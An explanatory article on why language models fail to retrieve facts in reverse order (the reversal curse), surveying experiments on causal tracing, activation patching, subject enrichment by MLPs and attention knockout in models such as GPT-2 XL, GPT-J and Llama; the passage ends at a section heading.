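# Why language models look facts up from the subject and fail to retrieve them from the object

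## Facts, queries and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that came next. This training also stores facts in the weights. Given the words "Tom Cruise's mother is", a well-trained model can continue with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" without consulting any document, but the same model often cannot say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. In 2023 researchers found that a model that learned a fact in one direction can fail when the question runs the other way, a problem known as the reversal curse.

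A fact of this kind has a subject, a relation and an object, and researchers write it as a triple, such as (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls the third part the attribute, a term that suits an object the model reads out of what it has stored about the subject. Which of the two people counts as the subject depends on the text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) treats the entity that comes first in the source passage as the subject and the later one as the object. A forward query names the subject and asks for the object, following the order in which the model learned the fact. A reverse query names the object and asks for the subject.

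Papers often shorten the two directions to "A is B" and "B is A". This shorthand can mislead because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping the names does not always produce a valid inverse. The relation has to change too. If training presents the fact as *A R B*, the reverse task is to predict *A* from *B* under the inverse relation *R*⁻¹. For example, the inverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise" is false, so a model that gives it a low probability has not made a mistake.

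### The 2023 experiments

The term comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. To control what a model had and had not met in training, they used invented facts. GPT-4 made up names and descriptions, for instance "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty of these facts appeared only with the name first, thirty only with the description first, and thirty in both orders, in separate documents. The last group was there to help, since a model might pick up from it that facts can be turned round. With thirty paraphrases for each fact and order, this came to 3,600 short documents. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3 on them (finetuning is further training of an already trained model) and questioned it in wordings that the training documents had not used. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

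| Order in training | Correct when the query keeps the order | Correct when the query reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The most telling comparison runs diagonally. In the lower left and upper right cells the task is identical: the prompt gives a description and the model has to produce a name. It succeeds 96.7% of the time if the description came first in training and never if the name did. So names are not hard to produce, and descriptions are not bad cues. (The 50.0% is lower partly because an exact match is a harsher test for a long description than for a name.)

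A model that scores zero could still have learned a weak link, if training made the correct name somewhat more likely but other names were still more likely. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training set, for four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs of each. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs, and in eleven the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. The reverse direction also failed with other training settings, a model from a different family (Llama-7b) and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents.

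The failure also occurs without finetuning, which matters because a small batch of odd facts added late may not be learned the way ordinary knowledge is. In *Physics of Language Models*, published within days of Berglund and colleagues' results, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. The models could learn to give a named person's birthplace or employer with high accuracy, but when the question listed the attributes and asked for the name, accuracy was practically 0%. It rose only if the training data already stated the facts in reverse order.

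In their second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. GPT-4 identified the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child–parent pairs. They then gave GPT-4 the parent from each pair and asked for a child. Because a parent may have several children, they asked ten times and counted a success if at least one answer named the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs, although it had named the parent correctly in all of them.

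This result is weaker evidence than the first, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from it tentative. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that Pfeiffer's name always came after Cruise's in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the reverse score for an unrelated reason. Llama-1 models had no such training, but they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

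### A fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a statement in one order and asked for it in the reverse order. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of them.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues ran the comparison more systematically on the same fictitious celebrities, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model reversed the facts almost perfectly. After finetuning on the dataset, its accuracy was near zero, worse than picking at random among the four candidate names. The finetuned model always chose names it had learned to produce as completions, whatever the description.

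These models can invert the relation between a mother and her son perfectly well when the sentence stating it is in front of them, so it would be wrong to say they don't understand it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this separately, in a controlled setting that separates word order from the meaning of the inverse relation, and concluded that word order causes the failure. The models fail before any reasoning, when they have to retrieve the subject's name from their weights.

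### Which facts are at issue

None of this applies to facts that appear in the training data in both orders. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that internet text probably contains the most common facts in both directions, while many others appear rarely, or only once and hence in one direction. For example, people sing the US anthem in one order, and GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but it answered incorrectly when given that next line and asked which line comes before it.

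A celebrity's parents are a mixed case because the fact links a famous name to an obscure one. A typical sentence about Cruise gives his date and place of birth and then mentions Pfeiffer at the end, and few writers have had reason to start from her. Zero to Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, notes that newer models usually answer the Pfeiffer question correctly, and hints that this has to do with the study's date, 2023. Presumably the many discussions of the study have since put the reversed fact into training data. The example still illustrates the problem, but it is no longer a useful way to test models for it.

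The gap persists in more recent models and on less familiar examples. Calderon and colleagues drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and looked at those a model had stored, as shown by its ability to supply the object when given the original passage up to that point. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts on forward questions and 74% on reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank to two points. Models had no such trouble when they could pick the answer from a list instead of producing it. These figures probably understate the effect of order, because "forward" here means the order in one Wikipedia passage, and other documents may well have stated the same fact the other way round.

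The failure is clearest for isolated facts that a model has seen in only one order. Related facts are a partial exception. When Lampinen and colleagues tested models on an invented hierarchy of categories and properties, finetuning alone gave some above-chance success on reversals. They suspect that related facts help the model make the connection indirectly. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may get from eagles to birds by association.

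### The parts of a transformer

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point to the training objective as the cause of this failure. It raises the probability of the later name given the earlier one, but doesn't guarantee the converse. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar account in terms of single weight updates. These accounts make the failure unsurprising, but they leave open what the trained network contains. The model's answers can't settle that either because, as Berglund and colleagues concede, a model predicts what people would write, so it could in principle have inferred the reverse fact and still not produce it. To find out, we have to examine the network's computation, which requires names for a few of its parts.

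The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (around 50,000 of them in the two GPT models that Geva and colleagues study). Names often break up: "Pietro Mennea" becomes *Piet*, *ro*, *Men*, *nea*. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. In Geva and colleagues' notation,

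$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, information that one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless some layer actively cancels it.

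Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head at a given position assigns a weight to each position it can read, applies a linear transformation to the vectors there, and adds their weighted sum to its own position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate sets of parameters determine where a head reads from and what it copies.

The causal mask sets the attention weight to zero for every later position, so a head can move information to a position only from that position and earlier ones. In "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the vector at *Cruise* would be the same if the sentence went on to name somebody else, but the vector at the end of *Pfeiffer* can include any of the information about Cruise from earlier positions.

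The MLP works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a formula that makes it look like a memory. Leaving out some details, it is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Each $k_u$ is a key, a pattern that the MLP compares with the incoming vector $x$. The function $g$ turns the strength of the match into a number, and the MLP multiplies the corresponding value vector $v_u$ by that number and adds the result to the stream. On this picture, a stored association is a key paired with its value.

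After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts a vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. Predicting the next word requires only the vector at the last token position of the prompt, called the answer position.

In the forward query "Tom Cruise's mother is", the answer position is *is*. The subject state is the vector at *Cruise*, the last token of the subject's name and the first position where the whole name is available. In the reverse query "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", the answer position is again *is*, and the object state is the vector at the last token of *Pfeiffer*. If the prompt also contains the sentence about Cruise's mother, attention heads can carry the name "Cruise" from there to the answer position. Otherwise, the model has to retrieve the name from its weights, using only the vectors that form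 as it processes Pfeiffer's name and the words after it. In the forward query, the model has to retrieve Pfeiffer's name from Cruise's in the same way, and it succeeds. What does the model look up in each direction, and from which position?

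## Causal tracing: which position a fact is looked up from

A model's internal vectors can hold information that the model never uses. When GPT-2 reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", information about the building may be present at several positions and in dozens of layers, but finding it there doesn't show that the answer depends on it. To learn which vectors affect the answer, researchers change them and watch the output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) does this for facts with a method called causal tracing.

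### Three runs of one prompt

The method puts the same prompt through the model three times.

In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every position after every layer.

In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to only the subject's token vectors before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which building the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

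The restored run starts with the same noise, but at one position and layer the researchers replace the damaged vector with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that single vector carried enough information to restore the answer while many others were still damaged.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean }x_i^{\ell}}[o]$ for its probability when the vector at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ has its clean value back. Then

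$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } x_i^{\ell} = P_{*,\,\text{clean }x_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct word, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one vector raises it again. Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion weights) gets right, with ten samples of noise for each fact. The noise cut the average probability of the correct word from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

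### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues found large indirect effects in two places. One, which they call the late site, is the answer position in the last layers. A large effect there was almost inevitable, because restoring the final vector at that position completely restores the prediction. The new finding was the early site, which is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, several words before the answer position.

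| What the researchers restored | Position | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| MLP contributions only | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Attention contributions only | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention contributions only | Answer position | about 8 |

The best layer differs from fact to fact. When it was chosen separately for each fact, restoring a single vector at the last subject token raised the average probability to 19.5%, recovering more than half of what the noise had removed. This position makes sense because the causal mask keeps information about later tokens out of the vector at "Space", where the subject could still be a space shuttle or a space station.

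The lower three rows separate the MLP and attention contributions that each layer adds to the stream. Restoring either contribution from just one layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The MLPs have most of the effect at the early site, while attention matters more at the late site.

To test what the MLPs do there, the researchers again restored the vector at the last subject token, but froze the MLP contributions at that position in their corrupted state so that the clean vector could not influence them. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change. This suggests that a low-layer vector identifies the Space Needle but the MLPs above it must still supply the facts, while a vector from a higher layer already contains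 what they added. Meng and colleagues hypothesise that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its memorised properties, which attention in later layers then copies to the answer position.

The early site might stand out only because the last subject token is also the last token with noise on it. To test this, Meng and colleagues put noise on the following token as well. The effects shrank somewhat but stayed at the last subject token. The early site also appeared with other kinds of noise, in two smaller versions of GPT-2, and in GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), although the layers at which the effects peaked varied.

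The rule has exceptions. When a model recalls the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it seems to be mainly "Madame", which suggests France but doesn't identify a person. So a model can start the lookup before the name is complete if its first part is informative enough.

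It is less clear that MLPs play the main role in every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model could complete. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar pattern. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from them, attention in the earliest layers had the larger effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and suggested that shallower models have to gather the pieces of a name within a layer or two. Depth can't fully explain the difference, because the Llama model in Choe and colleagues' main comparison has 16 layers and the Qwen model has 28. The disagreement is about which component matters at the end of the subject's name.

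### Relation first, entity later

Noise is imprecise, so researchers often take the replacement vector from another prompt instead. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the second prompt but replaces one of its vectors with the matching vector from the first. If this shifts the model's prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Activation patching is the general name for such replacements, and causal tracing is one form of it.

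*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used patching to find the layers at which the relation and the entity in a forward query take effect at the answer position. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. To test the relation, Agarwal copied in the answer-position vector from a prompt about the language of France, and counted a success if the model output "French". To test the entity, the vector came from a prompt about the capital of Japan, and success meant "Tokyo". Of the eight families of prompts, some were about facts, like these, and others were about words (past tenses, plurals, opposites). The table gives the first layer at which patching succeeded more than 40% of the time and did so again at the next layer tested.

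| Model | Layers in the model | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The exact layers depend on the threshold. With a 50% threshold, the gap in Llama-3.2-3B shrank from twelve layers to four, but the relation came first in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%.

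In a control experiment, Agarwal took the vector at the answer position from a prompt about the language of Japan and put it into a prompt about the capital of France. At the layers where this kind of patch worked best, the models answered with the equivalent of "French" 79% to 86% of the time and the equivalent of "Japanese" at most 11%. At that stage, the vector seems to specify that the answer should be a language, while the country still has to come from elsewhere.

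The model looks the fact up from the country's own position. When Agarwal replaced the vector at the entity's token, swapping "France" for "Japan", the answer switched in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers. Patching the answer position in those layers worked about 2.4% of the time. In late layers this reversed, and patching worked 88% to 97% of the time at the answer position and 2% to 4% at the entity's token. Agarwal describes this as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The reversal happened at about the layer where the previous table has the entity taking effect.

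In the first layers, swapping the vector for "France" with the one for "Japan" is nearly the same as retyping the prompt, so the model answers "Tokyo". This shows that the entity's identity is available early, but it doesn't show when the model attaches the capital to the country. (Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen MLPs is better evidence on that.) Patching later layers is more informative, because the answer still depends on the vector at the country's name more than halfway through each network.

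### Layer and position are separate claims

Meng and colleagues' claim about layers has held up less well than their claim about position. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, the layers with the strongest effects should be the best ones to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. They edited each fact with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for overwriting a fact in the weights of one MLP layer, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

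The tracing effect was not positively related to editing success. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages somewhat overstate how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so presumably much of the variation comes from the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some of them happen to store it, and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

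The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris in GPT-2 XL with three differently worded prompts and found the strongest effects at layers 16, 12 and 20. These are single examples, but they make it hard to assign a fact to a single layer.

None of this counts against the claim about position. For their main comparison, Hase and colleagues took the largest tracing effect in each layer, at whichever token it occurred, so they compared only layers. They grant that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and they note that ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison, which nobody had done for positions, would be stronger evidence. They also argue that tracing shows where a model carries information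 while it processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change to its weights would best alter the answer. Position matters far more than layer for the reversal curse, because the puzzle is why a lookup works from one name and fails from the other.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, point out that replacing a vector also erases everything earlier layers had put into it, so patching can't distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it along. So they finetuned four small models on facts about invented films, then ran the original models with the finetuned weights switched on only at selected token positions. Switching them on at the first actor's name and at the answer position recovered nearly all of the finetuned model's accuracy, while switching them on everywhere except those two positions recovered almost none. In some cases, one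 of the two positions was enough by itself. When the answer position was enough, the model must have found the new fact there, using a vector for the actor that contained nothing from the finetuning. At least for recently learned facts, the lookup starts at the subject's name, but some of the retrieval can happen at the answer position.

Restoring vectors one at a time can also miss components that only matter together. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run measure different quantities. They differ by an interaction term, which reflects how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For one task in GPT-2 XL, the two procedures' rankings of the attention heads had a correlation of only 0.10. The interaction term tends to be small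 when the clean and corrupted inputs are similar. Heavy noise on a name makes them quite different, so a weak effect in a causal trace is poor evidence that a vector plays no part.

### Tracing a question that starts from the object

A more basic limit of the standard experiment is that it can't show how well an object works as a cue. In "Tom Cruise's mother is", the answer, Pfeiffer's name, doesn't occur in the prompt, so there is no object state to restore. The experiment adds noise only to the subject, so the vectors before it are undamaged and restoring them has no effect. Within these limits, the experiment could show that the *last* subject token matters most, and that the middle layers matter there.

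The positions with large effects change when the noise is applied to different words. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) traced 1,207 statements in GPT-2 XL with noise on the relation words and found large effects at those words in early layers. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (2024) reports the same early effects and finds that attention layers matter as well as MLPs. Both studies still used forward prompts.

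The equivalent test for the reversal curse would use the prompt "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" and add noise to Pfeiffer's name. No published study appears to have traced such prompts in an autoregressive model, which predicts each word from the words before it. This may be partly because the total effect of the noise would be about zero, leaving nothing to restore. Berglund and colleagues found that after training in one direction, the correct name was no more likely than a random one when the model was tested in the other. The map would be blank, as it would for any question the model can't answer, so we couldn't use it to tell whether the object state lacks a pointer to the subject or a later step fails to use one.

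*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* measures the probability of the correct name after each layer in models that handle inverse relations. In the models that succeed, this probability starts to rise at around layer 5 of 12. But the prompts state the fact first ("A is the father of B. B is the son of"), so the model doesn't need to retrieve the name from its weights.

An informative trace would need to compare a model that gets the reverse query right with one that doesn't. Researchers could finetune two copies of the same model on invented facts, one with each fact in a single order and the other with both orders. They would then give both copies the reverse query and move vectors from the successful copy into the failing one, position by position. If the vector at the end of the object's name were enough to produce the subject, the failing copy must have been missing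 something there. If only vectors at the answer position helped, the missing step would come later. A control like Agarwal's, with vectors from a different object, would be needed to check that the patch brings in the right name and not just *a* name. A failed patch would be hard to interpret, because finetuning can change how a model encodes things and the failing copy might be unable to use the successful copy's vectors.

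Nief and colleagues come closest to this, but they swap weights instead of vectors. They trained one copy of a model on pairs of co-stars in a single order and another on both orders. They then replaced the first copy's weights with the second's at the answer position only, and tested whether the first copy could name the co-star. In Gemma and Llama models it often could, counting a success when the right name was among the five most likely next tokens. Most of the gain came from the last quarter of the layers, specifically the MLPs and the matrix that writes the attention heads' output into the residual stream. GPT-2 XL and Pythia showed much weaker retrieval at the answer position.

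The one-way copy's own weights had processed the name in the prompt, so the vector there identified the actor well enough for other weights to retrieve the co-star later. That vector may not have contained any link to the co-star. Co-starring is also an easy case because the relation is the same in both directions, whereas asking for a man's mother is a different question from asking for a woman's son.

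## How the subject's state fills with attributes and one is read out

After "Tom Cruise's", the next word could be "mother", "birthplace" or "films". Causal tracing shows that the lookup starts at the end of the subject, but not what the model adds to the vector there. Geva and colleagues found that the model mostly loads many facts about Cruise before it processes the relation, rather than fetching a single fact afterward. In their account, the early layers add many attributes to the subject state, a process they call enrichment. Information about the relation then travels to the answer position, where attention heads use it to extract one attribute from the subject state.

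The evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each tested on about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

### Enrichment

To see what a vector in the middle of the network contains, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to it, as if it had come from the last layer, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man", the list from the subject state at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the list starts with "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, and at layer 35 it includes "hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers".

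To count such words, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject and removed common words and short fragments, which left about 1,100 tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of a vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens that are among these tokens. At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it is much higher there than at the other positions they checked. The model's initial vectors for the name's tokens can't account for this, because their average has an attributes rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

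The measure is crude because it counts any word that appears near the subject on Wikipedia, so "circa" counts as an attribute of the Roman Republic. It also doesn't show that the model has stored how an attribute relates to the subject. "Apple" could rank high for Beats Music without any sign that Apple owns it. Geva and colleagues concede that the unembedding works poorly on early layers, so part of the rise may come from vectors becoming easier to read with it, though they doubt that this explains all of the rise.

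One experiment tested whether the attributes come from the MLPs or from attention by setting the contributions of each to zero at the last subject token, across ten consecutive layers at a time. Removing the early MLP contributions lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88% on average, compared with less than 30% for attention.

More recent models show enrichment too. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP contributions at a subject's position favour that subject's attributes over those of another subject in models including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Putting an irrelevant sentence such as "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" but left the enrichment of "Germany" almost unchanged. The MLPs also added associated words at the position of "Computers", although these weren't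 needed to complete the prompt.

So enrichment happens even without a question, and at entities other than the one a question is about. It should also happen at "Pfeiffer" in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", if the model has stored anything about her. (Kukreja and colleagues found no comparable enrichment at ordinary first names like "Mary" and "John", in a task that doesn't require facts about them.) For the reverse query to work the same way as the forward one, the attributes the model adds at "Pfeiffer" would have to include "Tom Cruise".

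How much attention contributes to enrichment varies between models, and the evidence is mixed. Choe and colleagues ran a version of the zeroing experiment with five layers at a time, counting words close in meaning to a known attribute as well as exact matches. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, removing early MLPs caused the large drop. In Qwen and Qwen-based DeepSeek models, removing early attention also caused a substantial drop. But Llama-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. A second test suggested that attention matters much less than MLPs even in a Qwen model. When they cut the most influential layers out of the causal trace in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the effect shrank by 84% for MLPs and only 8% for attention. Choe and colleagues think this test understates attention, because information can take another route when one is cut.

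### What the early MLPs do with a name

Some of attention's contribution may be to combine the tokens of a name rather than to retrieve stored facts. "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens, and only attention can move information about the first to the position of the second. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined this step in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

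The lookup of an athlete's sport can be reduced to a small part of the network. When the name is two tokens long, attention in the first two layers copies the first name to the surname's position. The next five MLPs convert the sum of the two names' representations into a representation of the sport. This reduced model gives the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

The MLPs have to respond to the combination of names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that says nothing about a person called Michael Duncan. A single neuron could detect one combination by computing

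$$\max(0,\; m + j - 1)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan (otherwise they are 0). The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. A model has too many entities to store for each to have its own neuron, so the team considered a version in which each neuron recognises several athletes and adds everything the model has stored about them. Errors from any one neuron would then wash out over many.

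This idea failed its tests. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs hurt performance significantly, but it would have done little harm if each neuron worked directly from the name. If the idea were right, the same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. The team also measured how strongly neurons respond to a full name beyond what its two parts would predict. The neurons connected directly to an important extracting head typically computed only about 23% of the extra response that reached it, and the rest came from combining in earlier layers.

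The team's other hypothesis was that the first MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique code, as a hash function does, and that later ones look the code up. The evidence partly supports this. The MLPs break up the simple "first name plus surname" structure of their input much more than MLPs with shuffled weights do. But the layers that were supposed only to scramble already contain some information about the sport. They also produce larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling wouldn't do.

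One neuron did have a fairly clear function. It responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it raised the model's average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It also responded to "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so it isn't purely about baseball.

The team reports that they mostly failed to work out how the five MLPs perform the lookup, and they suspect there may be little more to find. No rule connects the name Tim Duncan to basketball, so the network has to memorise that pair separately from every other pair, and nothing in particular about training favours arranging the pairs in a way people can read. The study covers one model and a choice between three sports, so it can't show that other facts are equally hard to interpret. It does give a reason to treat the early MLPs as a large lookup table that takes the combined name as input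 and outputs a set of attributes.

The model doesn't look up a subject's attributes in one place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer. They first froze the subject's vectors after a given layer and supplied them to all later layers. On average, Llama 3.1 8B could still answer correctly with vectors frozen after layer 4.6 of 32, and Qwen3 8B after layer 8.0 of 36. The subject state is therefore usable very early, even though attention heads may read it much later.

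Hochman and colleagues then tried to skip layers within this early stretch by substituting vectors from a prompt about another subject. Most facts needed several layers, but 33% of the paths in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one. When they allowed the search to run deeper into the network, they found a different set of layers that also worked for about 80% of the facts in each model. It isn't clear whether the models use these deeper routes when they run normally. Hochman and colleagues call the idea that a fact sits in particular MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", and they think the spread of facts across layers may explain why the best layers to edit are often not the ones that tracing highlights.

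### The relation arrives first

The subject state may contain dozens of attributes, so the answer position needs to know which one to take. To find out when information reaches it, Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout. They chose a source position, such as the last subject token, and prevented the answer position from reading it. In the notation of the causal mask, they set

$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

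for the answer position $r$ and the source position $c$, in every head. The attention weight between the two then becomes zero. They did this for nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Unlike causal tracing, this shows at which layers the answer position needs to read the source position.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the answer position takes in the relation first and information from the subject later.

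These figures include an artefact. In GPT models, blocking the first token of a prompt does a lot of damage whatever the token is, and in many of these prompts the first token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but the two peaks remained in the same order.

Another test restricted which of the subject's tokens the answer position could read. When it could read only the last one, the model usually kept its prediction. When it could read only the first, or only the one before last, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This agrees with causal tracing, which is a quite different method.

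Word order could complicate this account. In "The headquarters of WWE is in", the relation comes before the subject, so the vector at "WWE" can already encode that the question is about headquarters. The early layers could then load only the needed fact. When Geva and colleagues analysed such prompts separately, information from the subject still moved to the answer position in the same range of layers. Blocking the relation had a larger effect than before, spread over more layers, which they attributed to the first-token artefact. This shows that the timing is similar in both orders, but not that the subject state has the same contents.

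Words before the subject can change what its state contains. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. They took the subject state from a prompt with one year and put it into the same prompt with another year. In all four models they tested, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, this raised the score of the team for the first year and lowered the score of the team for the second. The scores of teams from other years hardly changed. A general "2010" component, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the year had mostly changed what the models loaded about the specific subject.

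The subject state can differ each time the same name appears, but in "Tom Cruise's mother is", the word "mother" comes too late to affect it.

Knockout gives similar results outside English. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the experiment with hand-marked relation words and found that information from both the subject and the relation reaches the answer position in layers 10 to 20, for English and non-English prompts.

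Information about the relation seems to reach the answer position from several places. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell which of five relations a Llama or Qwen model was about to complete. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time when given what each attention head adds at the answer position, and about 65% of the time when given only what the heads had taken from the last token of the subject's name. Chance would be 20%, so what the heads take from the subject already depends partly on the relation.

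### Extracting the attribute

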